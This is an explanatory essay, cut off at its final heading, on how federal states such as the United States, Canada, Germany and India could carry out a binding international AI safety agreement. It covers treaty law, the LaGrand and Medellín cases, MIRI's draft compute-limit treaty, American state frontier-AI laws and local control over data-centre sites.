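# How federal states could implement international agreements on AI safety

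## From signing a treaty to applying it in a federation

A federation is a country whose constitution divides law-making power between a national government and constituent units, such as the states of the United States, India and Australia, the provinces of Canada, the cantons of Switzerland and the Länder of Germany. In nearly all federations the national government negotiates and signs treaties. But the units may hold the power to carry a treaty out, because they often control policing, land use or business licensing. This division has complicated treaties on labour standards, family law, pollution and weapons. It would probably also complicate a binding agreement between countries to limit or oversee the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, since AI companies and data centres in a federation are located in its states or provinces.

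Suppose a national government ratifies an agreement that requires each party to admit foreign inspectors to its largest data centres, where companies train AI models on specialised chips. Most of the country's data centres are in one province, whose premier campaigned against the agreement. When the inspectors arrive, the provincial police decline to escort them, and the site's owner cites provincial trespass law and refuses to let them in. The national minister apologises to the other parties and explains that property and policing are provincial matters.

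Under international law, the country has almost certainly broken the agreement. It is harder to say whether the minister could have got the gate open, and the answer differs between federations.

### Which countries are federations

The Swiss jurist Luzius Wildhaber concluded in *Distribution of Powers Between Federal Government and Member Units* (1971) that no single criterion separates a federation from a unitary state. He looked for constituent units with a constitutionally protected sphere of their own, a share in national decision-making, and a guaranteed say in how powers are divided between the two levels.

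The federations that matter most to AI are the United States, Canada, Germany, India, Australia, Brazil, Switzerland, Belgium, the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia. China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and South Korea are unitary. Of the two countries with the most frontier developers (companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability), the United States therefore faces the full difficulty of applying a treaty in a federation, and China largely avoids it. Unitary states can face a milder version. The United Kingdom, for example, has legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, though Parliament in London can legally override them.

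Constituent units also differ greatly in population. Uttar Pradesh, in India, had more than 166 million people according to Arban (2024), more than many entire federations, and the Flemish Region has almost 60% of Belgium's population. One unit's refusal to implement a treaty can therefore put most of a country beyond the treaty's practical reach. Data centres could be even more concentrated than people, because they cluster where power and land are cheap.

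### Where a constituent unit can delay or block a treaty

National negotiators first bargain over a treaty's text. Constituent units such as provinces seldom have a right to take part, but a province that regulates the electricity grid may have information the negotiators need. It can also announce early that it will not cooperate, and other countries will then give less weight to the national government's promises.

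Signing a treaty shows that a government supports the text but, for most large treaties, does not yet bind the country. Few constituent units can prevent their federal government from signing. Belgium is the main exception, because its regions and communities conclude treaties themselves in their own fields, and a treaty that covers both federal subjects and theirs also needs their agreement.

Ratification binds the country to a treaty, and constitutions usually require a vote first. The states or provinces often have a formal way to influence that vote. In Germany, the governments of the Länder sit in the upper house, the Bundesrat. In the United States, a treaty needs the approval of two thirds of the senators present, and each state elects two senators regardless of population.

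A federation may also decline to ratify a treaty. The jurists Georges Scelle and Pitman Potter argued in the 1930s that international law gives every country full treaty-making power, so a federation may not use its constitution as a reason for staying out of a treaty. Wildhaber rejected this, arguing that no country has a duty to ratify anything. But international law can require a federation to perform the treaties it does conclude, however it divides power at home. This gives a cautious national government a reason to stay out, since it would be in breach if it joined and then failed to deliver, while refusing to join breaks no law.

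After ratifying a treaty, a federation has to implement it through laws, budgets, agencies and enforcement. A legislature has to authorise inspectors to enter sites, set penalties for obstructing them and protect the trade secrets they will see. If the constitution assigns those subjects to the states or provinces, each of their legislatures may have to pass its own statute. Any of them can reject the bill, weaken it or never schedule it, and the treaty's deadline will still apply.

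Even with the statutes in place, the federation still has to enforce them. National laws often depend on local police, planning officers, prosecutors and judges who are employed by the constituent units. A state court can suspend an inspection while it hears the owner's objections, and a planning office can delay a permit for the inspectors' equipment.

Much of this reflects an old fear, which Wildhaber described among constituent units in West Germany and Canada, that the national government would sign treaties on subjects under their jurisdiction and then claim the power to legislate on those subjects to carry out the treaties. If the units keep that power but cannot make treaties themselves, the national government can conclude treaties on those subjects but depends on the units to carry them out.

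### Direct application and application by statute

How much a province can obstruct a treaty depends partly on how treaties enter domestic law. In some countries, including the United States and Switzerland, a ratified treaty can be domestic law, and courts may apply it without a further statute. Lawyers call such a treaty self-executing. In others, such as Canada and Australia, a treaty does not change domestic rights and duties until a legislature enacts a statute.

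Direct application works best for short, exact duties that a judge or an official can carry out without further legislation, such as informing a detained foreigner of the right to contact the consulate. A duty to admit inspectors to data centres is much less suitable, because a judge enforcing it would need to know which sites it covers, how much notice the owner gets, who may copy what, and what the penalty is for refusal. An AI safety agreement would probably need statutes on these points even in countries that apply some treaties directly.

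### The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets the general rules for treaties. Article 26 requires the parties to perform a treaty in good faith, and Article 27 bars them from using their internal law to justify a failure to perform. Under Article 29, a treaty binds each party for its entire territory unless the parties intended otherwise. Doehring's *The Scope of the Territorial Application of Treaties* quotes the 1966 draft of this rule, by which a treaty "extends to the entire territory of each party". Because the parties may agree otherwise, they can include special terms for federations, known as federal clauses.

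Article 46 contains the narrow exception. A country may escape a treaty if its consent violated its own law on the power to conclude treaties, but only if the rule was of fundamental importance and the violation was manifest, meaning objectively evident to any other country acting normally and in good faith. This does not help the minister in the example, because the complaint there is that the national government lacks the power to carry out the treaty, and Article 46 concerns only the power to conclude it. Some theorists once held that each level of a federation should make treaties only within its own sphere. Article 46 would then apply more widely, but Wildhaber found no federation that had ever worked that way. Belgium has since come closest. If its national government signed alone on a regional subject, it might be able to invoke Article 46, though the other parties could reply that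 nobody outside Belgium would have noticed the defect.

The United States has signed the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties but never ratified it. That matters little here, because the rule that a state cannot use its domestic law to excuse breaking a treaty is older than the Convention. In 1923 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, rejected Germany's argument that its neutrality orders justified closing the Kiel Canal to the steamship *Wimbledon*. In 1932 the same court held, in a dispute over the Free City of Danzig, that a state cannot invoke its own constitution against another state to avoid its obligations.

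### Responsibility for what a province does

Once a treaty binds a country, a separate body of law determines whose conduct counts as the country's own. The International Law Commission, a body of jurists that drafts codifications of international law for the United Nations, set out the rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. A country commits a breach when conduct that international law attributes to it conflicts with one of its obligations. That conduct can be a failure to act. The Commission's commentary gives the example of a country that promises to enact a uniform law and does not. The country has broken its promise, and the other parties need not show that the failure harmed them. A province's failure to pass an inspection statute could therefore be a breach even before any inspection had taken place.

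Article 4 attributes to a country the conduct of all its organs, including those of "a territorial unit of the State". The commentary cites a long line of cases in support. In 1951, a Franco-Italian commission held Italy responsible under its peace treaty for a decree by the autonomous region of Sicily. In the *Pellat* case of 1929, a French-Mexican commission went further and held that a federation answers for its states even where the constitution gives the central government no control over them. The commentary notes two exceptions. When a constituent unit with treaty-making power concludes its own agreement, the other party may agree to pursue only that unit. A federal clause may also limit the federation's duties under a particular treaty.

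International law does not normally attribute a private company's conduct to the country, so the data centre owner's decision to keep the gate locked is not in itself an act of the country. The country is responsible, however, for its own failure to take the measures needed to open the gate. The police are an organ of the state, so their refusal to help counts as the country's own conduct.

### LaGrand

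The best-known modern test of these rules is the LaGrand case. In January 1982 police in Arizona arrested Karl and Walter LaGrand, German brothers who had lived in the United States since early childhood, after an attempted bank robbery in which the bank's manager was murdered. An Arizona court sentenced both to death. Under the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations, a separate treaty, the authorities should have told the brothers without delay that they could contact the German consulate. They did not formally do so until December 1998, although the consulate had learned of the case from the brothers in 1992.

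When the brothers raised the breach in federal court, the judges refused to consider it because the brothers had not raised it earlier in state court, a rule called procedural default. Arizona executed Karl on 24 February 1999 and set Walter's execution for 3 March.

Germany applied to the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between countries, on the evening of 2 March 1999. The next day the judges ordered the United States to take "all measures at its disposal" to prevent the execution until they had decided the case, and to send the order to the governor of Arizona. They held in the order, *LaGrand Case (Germany v. United States of America)* (1999), that a country is responsible for the acts of any of its competent authorities, "whatever they may be", and that the governor had to comply with the international undertakings of the United States.

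The governor had already rejected a 60-day reprieve that the state's clemency board recommended. The State Department forwarded the order without comment. The US Solicitor General told the Supreme Court that such orders were not binding, and the Court denied Germany's request. Arizona executed Walter LaGrand that day.

The International Court of Justice gave its judgment two years later, in *LaGrand Case (Germany v. United States of America)* (2001). The United States had defended itself partly by citing the short time available and partly by citing its character as "a federal republic of divided powers". The judges found by thirteen votes to two that it had breached the order. They found by fourteen to one that the failure to inform the brothers breached the consular treaty, as the United States had conceded, and by the same margin that applying procedural default in this case was a further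 breach.

The judges explained that the order did not require the United States to achieve a particular result or to use powers it lacked. They faulted the national authorities for doing less than they could have done. For instance, the authorities had not even asked the governor for a temporary stay. The judges also listed the governor's refusal among the steps that put the country in breach. A federation's liability therefore depends heavily on a treaty's wording. If an AI safety agreement obliged each party to take all measures at its disposal to admit inspectors, a federation with weak powers over its provinces could comply even if a province kept the inspectors out. Under a flat duty to admit them, a province's refusal would put the country in breach.

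The remedy was also modest. Germany had not asked for compensation, and Walter LaGrand had been dead for two years. The judges required the United States to allow review of the conviction and sentence, by means of its own choosing, where a future breach of the consular duty led to severe penalties. Even that proved hard to enforce at home. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that a later judgment of the international court on the same duty did not bind the Texas courts without a statute. State responsibility gives the other parties a legal claim, but that is a poor substitute for access to an inspection site, where evidence can disappear within hours.

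### Lack of power, lack of will and lack of capacity

Failures at the provincial gate look alike from abroad, but they have different causes and call for different remedies.

Sometimes the national government has no legal power to act. Wildhaber's example was Canada, where the federal government could not carry out treaties in fields that belonged to the provinces. A tribunal may hesitate to hold a country responsible in such a case, even when the conduct is clearly attributable to it. In 1997 the appeals chamber of the war-crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia considered an official who withholds evidence against his government's instructions, where the central authorities have no "legal or factual means" to enforce the tribunal's request. It left the trial judges to decide, case by case, whether to hold the country itself accountable. A national government that lacks the power to act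 needs a constitutional change, an agreement with the provinces or a treaty that allows for the limit.

In other cases, officials have the power to act but don't want to use it. Arizona's governor could have granted the reprieve that the clemency board recommended, and the Supreme Court could have granted a short stay, as one of its members urged. National governments hold back as well. Wildhaber counted the United States, Switzerland and Australia as legally free to make treaties on subjects their states or cantons normally govern, but inhibited by domestic politics. A new statute does little to overcome such reluctance, but money, a role in the negotiations or political pressure may do more.

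Other officials would comply if they knew how. The original breach in *LaGrand* was of a duty that falls on arresting officers, and the United States has a great many of them. By 2001 the State Department had distributed over 60,000 copies of a booklet on consular notification and over 400,000 pocket cards to federal, state and local officials, and was running training programmes. The judges accepted this as a sufficient general assurance against repetition, while noting that no country could promise never to fail again. AI inspections would involve far fewer officials, but each would need much scarcer skills. A provincial agency could fully support the agreement and still be of little use to inspectors if none of its staff could read a data centre's chip inventory.

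## What an AI safety agreement would require, and who regulates those matters now

As of early December 2026, no binding international agreement limits the development of advanced AI. The best guides to what one would require are a few published drafts and campaign demands, and the narrower promises that governments have made to each other. Some of the proposed duties concern matters that national governments already handle, such as export control. Others involve zoning, policing and university research, which states and provinces control in many federations.

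### Duties in published drafts

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit whose researchers expect superhuman AI built with present methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a model text for a coalition that the United States and China would lead and other countries would join. It borrows heavily from arms-control treaties, describes its numbers as best guesses, and acknowledges that the political will to adopt such an agreement does not yet exist. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, also modelled partly on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

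The central duty in the MIRI draft is to limit training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that chips perform while adjusting a model. Each party must ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and any further training of existing models that uses more than 10²³. Any run above 10²² needs an advance report covering all the code and data, plus written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3×10²⁴ FLOP, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit computation instead.

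To enforce the limit, governments would have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force, each party would submit a register of every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would list each cluster's location and the type, number and serial numbers of its chips, and the party would update it every 90 days. All such clusters would have to be in declared facilities that inspectors could reach quickly, for instance within 12 hours of an international airport. If there were too many sites to monitor, the party would have to merge them. Moving chips, even within one country, would require 14 days' notice and the approval of the agreement's international agency, the Coalition Technical Body.

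The parties would also accept continuous monitoring of every declared site by inspectors, cameras and measurements of power and network traffic. If monitoring could not give enough assurance, the owner would have to switch off the chips. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds that any signatory could request a challenge inspection, in which neutral inspectors examine a facility at short notice, and that a party would have five days to answer an inquiry about its compliance.

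The draft's restrictions on research would reach furthest into domestic life. They cover work on better training methods and more efficient AI chips, and a party could not fund, host, teach or publish research that the international agency had prohibited. Each party would amend its statutes where necessary and create or empower a domestic agency to keep in touch with researchers, penalise violations and receive reports of accidental discoveries.

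Proposals from outside MIRI more often include two other kinds of duty, licensing and bans on stated capabilities or uses. Under licensing, a frontier developer would need a government permit to operate or to train a large model. Scher and colleagues mention licensing among the alternatives to their plan, which requires approval for individual training runs but does not license companies. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, published on the website *red lines*, proposes bans. It launched in September 2025 with more than 200 prominent signatories, who urge governments to agree by the end of 2026 on clear, verifiable limits with robust enforcement. The campaign's examples include AI control over nuclear launches and systems that copy themselves without human approval. Checking a capability ban would mostly involve testing models, which a developer can permit from a single office. This would be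 much easier for a federation than keeping a register of chips spread over fifty states.

The American precedents in the MIRI draft are nearly all federal. Scher and colleagues cite the Act of Congress that implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention, the amendments to the Clean Air Act that followed the Montreal Protocol on ozone, and the constitutional power to take private property for public use with compensation. These are good precedents for Congress, but they leave open what the states would have to do or could refuse to do.

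The draft's procedure for urgent changes would be particularly awkward for a federation. In an emergency, the head of the international agency could immediately change the training thresholds, the size of a covered cluster or the boundaries of restricted research. The change would hold for thirty days pending approval by the council of leading parties, initially the United States and China. If the rules were in provincial statutes, each statute would have to adopt the current international limits automatically. Otherwise, ten legislatures might have to reconvene whenever the limits changed.

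### What governments have agreed in talks

Governments have committed to much less. After a September 2026 summit in Washington, China and the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI in November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy noted in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit produced no formal AI agreement.

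On 10 November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the planned dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When the leaders met in Shenzhen the following week, President Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while President Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). But they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, Bessent said afterwards in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). They were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

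The US federal government could keep a promise about military decisions without the states' help, because the armed forces are federal. A channel for sharing AI incidents with other governments would depend more on the states, because the federal government can only pass on incidents it knows about, and the US laws that require AI companies to report them are state laws.

### Which government controls each matter

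The table shows which level of government now regulates each of the main duties in five federations. It describes current practice, but in some of these countries a treaty can itself widen the national legislature's powers.

| Duty, and the matter it touches | United States | Canada | Germany | Australia | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chip sales and transfers (export and trade) | Federal | Federal | EU and federal | Federal | Union (national) |
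| Licensing developers, limiting training, reporting incidents (corporate regulation) | Shared; states act where Congress has not | Shared; provinces regulate most business | EU and federal | Mainly federal | Mainly Union |
| Moving chips into declared sites (land use) | States, through counties and cities | Provinces and municipalities | Federal framework; Länder and municipalities decide | States and local councils | States |
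| Monitoring or cutting off power (electricity) | States for retail supply and siting; federal for interstate wholesale trade | Provinces; federal for exports and nuclear power | Federal law; federal and Länder regulators | States, through a joint national scheme | Shared |
| Opening a closed site, finding hidden chips (policing) | Mostly state and local; federal agencies for federal crimes | Provinces, some of which hire the federal police | Mostly Länder | States; federal police for federal crimes | States |
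| Compensation and lawsuits after harm (liability) | State law unless Congress overrides it | Provinces | Federal civil code and EU rules | State law and a shared consumer law | Shared |
| Restricting research (universities) | States run public universities; federal money and export rules apply | Provinces; federal research grants | Länder | Mostly founded under state law; federal funding and regulation | Shared; Union sets standards |

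National governments have almost complete control only over exports and trade. A ministry in the United States, Canada, Australia or India could order companies to report chip sales abroad without consulting states or provinces. According to AsiaOne, the US Commerce Department used this power in November 2026 to restrict Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. Germany's government has less control because trade policy and the supervision of general-purpose AI models lie largely with the European Union.

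The position is almost the reverse for land use and policing. In all five countries, the officials who approve a building or respond to a dispute at its gate usually work for a state, a Land, a province or a municipality. Most of the legal uncertainty concerns the matters in the rows between these extremes. Canada, for example, tried to regulate high-impact AI systems through a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which lapsed when the prime minister suspended Parliament in January 2025. In India, both levels may legislate on matters listed as shared, and national law normally prevails in a conflict.

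### American state laws on frontier developers

In the United States, the states acted before the federal government. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

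Every covered developer must report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The Act protects whistleblowers, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to large developers, defined by the same revenue threshold, and requires them to publish safety frameworks. They have only 72 hours to report incidents, and a first violation of the act can bring a fine of up to $1 million. The state had opened registration for covered companies by November 2026, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) in The Paypers, a payments trade publication. Illinois enacted a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises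 the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), called it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028.

The three laws are disclosure laws, and an international agreement like MIRI's would need much more. None of them caps the scale of training or requires developers to hold a licence. SB 53's threshold is a training run a hundred times larger than the largest the MIRI draft allows, so a developer could far exceed the agreement's limit without coming under the California law.

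The state laws would still be useful to a national government, mainly for reporting. California officials may pass incident reports to the federal government, though SB 53 does not require it. If the federal government had to answer a foreign inquiry within five days, as in the MIRI draft, the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents to California would be too long. Federal officials could ask the company directly, but without a federal statute the company could decline.

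SB 53 also provides a way to avoid duplicate reporting. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal reporting standard that is at least as strict as the state's, and a developer may then comply with that standard instead. A federal agency could therefore take over incident reporting without first winning a court case against California.

### The dispute over federal pre-emption

Most of the current American argument about federalism and AI concerns pre-emption, or whether national law should displace state laws like these. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to identify the most onerous state laws and to make some federal broadband money unavailable to states that keep them. The Federal Communications Commission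 and the Federal Trade Commission were told to consider whether federal rules could override state ones.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so its effect depends on the courts and on Congress. One ground for lawsuits listed in the order is that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. That argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court, in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, let stand California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the pigs lived in other states. A frontier-AI law that applies equally to companies inside and outside the state looks similar to the pork ban.

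Free speech may be a stronger ground for a legal challenge. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they define and moderate hate speech and other contested categories. A developer could argue that requiring it to publish a safety framework also compels speech. Requirements to file confidential incident reports seem less vulnerable, because many industries already file similar accident reports. Litigation might therefore reduce what the public learns about frontier models but leave in place the state offices that receive incident reports.

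Congress has the clearest power to settle the question but has so far been reluctant to use it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the bill would override some state laws and would allow the government to block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws because it was not precise enough.

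Under the MIRI draft, an inspector can stop a medium-sized training run by withholding approval. If Congress adopted the leaked bill's standard, the United States would need a further statute before it could carry out an agreement like MIRI's, even if no state objected. A moratorium on state AI laws would only remove state rules, so a federal law would still have to create the inspectors, chip registers and penalties.

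In the same order, Trump asked his advisers to draft a national framework for Congress, but told them not to propose overriding state laws on child safety, the states' own use of AI, or AI computing and data-centre infrastructure, apart from general reforms to permitting. So although he wanted a single national rule for AI, he left most decisions about where data centres go to the states.

### Local control of data-centre sites

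American states usually delegate those decisions to counties and cities, and many residents have turned against data centres. On 3 November 2026 voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents objected to higher utility bills, water use and air pollution.

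The voters were mostly objecting to a data centre near them, so their votes don't necessarily show support for an AI safety agreement, even though fewer data centres mean less computing capacity. An agreement could bring new data centre construction to their area. The MIRI draft lets large data centres stay where they are, under private ownership, but moves smaller clusters into bigger monitored sites. Scher and colleagues expect that some of those sites would need new capacity, so a treaty might require a county that had just voted against a data centre to accept an extension.

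The federal government can often build despite a county's opposition. It can take land by compulsory purchase without the state's consent, a power the Supreme Court confirmed in *Kohl v. United States* in 1876. It can also build on land it already owns, where local zoning generally does not apply. In 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its own sites, in Idaho, Kentucky, Tennessee and South Carolina, for AI data centres. These sites would still need electricity and water, and state regulators and local utilities have a large say over both.

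In some places, controlling electricity can be as effective as controlling land. Since 2023 the government of Quebec has decided which new industrial projects of five megawatts or more receive power from the provincial utility. A province with that authority can influence where data centres are built without regulating AI. It could also help inspectors, because the utility knows which customers use unusual amounts of power.

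### Experience in other federations

*Governing AI in Federal Systems* (Whittington, Thomas and Clinch, 2026) summarises a May 2026 meeting in Washington of 17 experts from nine countries, convened by the Forum of Federations, an international organisation that studies federal government. The discussion was mostly about governments that want to use AI in public services, and the summary gives examples rather than the data a treaty negotiator would want. Its account of why national plans fail in provinces is still relevant, because a safety agreement would pass through the same offices.

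Uneven capacity was a recurring problem. In Brazil, the state of Goiás was the first to pass its own AI laws and set up formal AI education programmes, while some other states had barely started. Participants also described a gap in Pakistan, Ethiopia and Brazil between national strategies and what states and municipalities carried out. Often the national government had written an ambitious plan without checking whether the units responsible for it had the staff and money. A treaty that required every state to maintain an AI inspectorate would risk failing for the same reason.

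Disagreement between national and constituent governments is harder to resolve with money. Whittington and colleagues point out that constituent units that dislike a national policy are free to adopt a different one in areas under their exclusive jurisdiction. They single out data-centre construction as especially contentious in places with limited water and energy.

Germany has tried to improve coordination by creating a Permanent Conference of Digital Ministers, in which federal and Länder ministers discuss digital policy and AI. The conference cannot make binding decisions, so each government carries out its agreements voluntarily. That may be enough to align strategies for digital services, but it would be a weak basis for promising foreign governments that every large chip cluster in Germany would be on a register within 120 days.

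### How much the division of powers would matter

One view is that federalism would hardly matter to an AI agreement, because only a handful of companies train frontier models, and they sell to national and global markets. The chip supply chain is even more concentrated. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest features. A national government that controls exports and can legislate for a few large companies could reach all of them without relying on its states or provinces.

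Existing inspections support this view. Scher and colleagues note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and that American slaughterhouses cannot operate without federal inspectors on site. The slaughterhouse example is slightly overstated, because some plants that sell only within their own state have state inspectors instead. Data centres are private businesses too, and their owners would have strong commercial reasons to cooperate with a federal regulator that could shut them down.

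The opposing view is based on the physical location of AI infrastructure. A model may be used worldwide, but the chips that trained it were in a particular county and drew power from a particular grid. An inspection could therefore depend on local police and state judges, as in the earlier example of the locked gate. Even without a hostile governor, an ordinary dispute could delay the inspection while state institutions handled it at their normal speed.

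Which view is more accurate depends mainly on how small a cluster the agreement covers. By the MIRI draft's calculations, 16 H100 chips would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. On the same assumptions, they would need 200 years to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶, which a site with 100,000 such chips would pass in about 12 days. An agreement that covered only training above California's threshold could therefore concentrate on very large sites. Scher and colleagues think that such sites are hard to hide because of their size and power use, and that intelligence agencies could probably locate sites with as few as 10,000 chips. A national regulator could post inspectors at each large site, and state governments would be needed mainly when something went wrong.

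MIRI compares a cluster of 16 chips to the one at a well-funded university laboratory, so a register with that threshold would include public universities that answer to state governments, as well as many businesses that have never dealt with an AI regulator. Scher and colleagues doubt that clusters of 1,000 chips would be easy to find, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. They would rely on domestic authorities to require reports, examine sales records, interview technicians and investigate suspected smuggling. The United States has far more state and local police than federal agents, and state universities hold their own purchasing records.

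The research restrictions would affect still more people and institutions. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, which a national agency could keep track of. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, many of them from universities. In Germany and Canada, the Länder and the provinces are responsible for universities, so a national agency would need their help to stop a line of research there, or a firm legal basis for acting without it.

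Timing is a problem at any threshold if state legislatures have to act. The Texas legislature, for instance, holds a regular session of 140 days every two years. If an agreement with a 120-day deadline entered into force just after a session ended, the state could miss the deadline by more than a year unless the governor called a special session. This gives American negotiators a strong reason to put the essential duties in a federal statute. In a federation whose national legislature cannot pass such a statute, the deadline would have to change.

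## Federations whose national legislature can carry out a treaty

In the United States, Australia, India and Malaysia, the national legislature can pass a statute to carry out a treaty, even on many subjects that normally belong to the states. Each country could therefore implement an AI safety agreement through one national law, without waiting for every state legislature to act. The power has limits in all four countries, and American judges and scholars disagree about where the American limits lie.

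### How a treaty becomes American law

The Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the US Constitution makes treaties part of "the supreme law of the land", together with the Constitution and federal statutes. The House of Representatives does not vote on treaties, but a statute to implement one needs a majority in both the House and the Senate. Congress can also override a treaty in domestic law by passing a later statute, which leaves the country in breach of the treaty under international law.

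The US Senate's two-thirds rule for approving treaties gives small states a lot of weight. Thirty-four senators can block a treaty, and the 17 least populous states elect that many with less than a tenth of the country's people. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26 in 1997. Two years later it voted 51 to 48 against a treaty banning nuclear tests, after opponents argued, among other things, that other countries could cheat undetected. An AI agreement would probably meet the same objection, because small training runs are hard to find.

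### Missouri v. Holland

In 1913 Congress limited the hunting of migratory birds. Such a law would seem ordinary now, according to Princeton University's *Missouri v. Holland*, but the Supreme Court then mostly treated the states and the nation as equals, each supreme in its own sphere. Two federal trial courts struck the law down, accepting the argument that the states owned the game within their borders. In 1916 the United States made a treaty with Great Britain, which handled Canada's foreign relations, to protect birds that migrate between the United States and Canada. Congress passed a new hunting law in 1918 to carry out the treaty, and Missouri sued to stop a federal game warden, Ray Holland, from enforcing it.

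In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), a U.S. Supreme Court case about a treaty with Britain to protect migratory birds, Missouri's lawyers warned that if a treaty could take over powers reserved to the states, the president and the Senate could use one to control elections or health laws, or even to give a state away. The federal government replied that the Constitution forbids the states to make treaties, so if the nation could not make this promise to Britain, nobody could.

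Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for seven of the nine justices, upheld both the treaty and the statute. The Tenth Amendment reserves to the states only the powers that the Constitution does not delegate to the national government, and the Constitution expressly delegates the treaty power. If the treaty was valid, the statute was too, because Congress may pass laws that are "necessary and proper" for executing the government's powers. The treaty violated no express prohibition in the Constitution, and it protected a national interest of "very nearly the first magnitude" that the United States could not protect without another country's help.

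Much of this reasoning applies to an AI agreement, which would also depend on another country's restraint. But Holmes also stressed that the birds only passed through Missouri. A data centre stays in one place, and a state challenging an AI treaty would surely point that out. That argument would probably not succeed on its own, because the risks the agreement addresses would cross borders even if the chips did not.

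Holmes accepted that the treaty power has limits but did not say what they were. The Supreme Court identified one in *Reid v. Covert* (1957), when it overturned the court-martial convictions of two civilian women who had killed their husbands on American bases abroad. The government had relied partly on agreements with the host countries. Four justices wrote that no agreement with a foreign country can free the government from the Constitution's restraints, and they said *Missouri v. Holland* was different because it concerned only the states' reserved powers. The MIRI draft's ban on publishing certain research would therefore have to survive a free-speech challenge.

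### Medellín v. Texas

Mexico brought a case similar to *LaGrand*. In 2004 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had failed to tell 51 named Mexicans of their right to contact their consulate, and that it owed them a review of their convictions and sentences even where state rules barred late claims. President George W. Bush stated in a 2005 memorandum that the United States would comply by having state courts give effect to the judgment. José Medellín, one of the 51, was on death row in Texas for murder. He asked the state's courts for the review, and they dismissed his application.

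The Supreme Court upheld the dismissal by six votes to three in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). In the main opinion, Chief Justice John Roberts focused on the wording of the United Nations Charter, under which each member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's judgments. He read the phrase as a promise that the president and Congress would act later, so judges could not apply it directly. The Charter's only remedy for non-compliance is an appeal to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto.

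Roberts also held that the president's memorandum could not displace Texas's rules, because turning a treaty that is not self-executing into domestic law is a job for Congress. Texas executed Medellín in August 2008. Oklahoma's governor had commuted the death sentence of Osbaldo Torres, another of the 51, four years earlier, so the outcome depended on which state held the prisoner.

An AI agreement would probably use similar wording, such as a promise that each party "shall require" developers to report training runs. An American judge would almost certainly read this as a duty for Congress to carry out by statute. Negotiators could state that the treaty is self-executing, but American lawyers generally accept that a treaty cannot by itself create federal crimes or spend federal money, and an inspection system would need both penalties and a budget.

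### Bond v. United States

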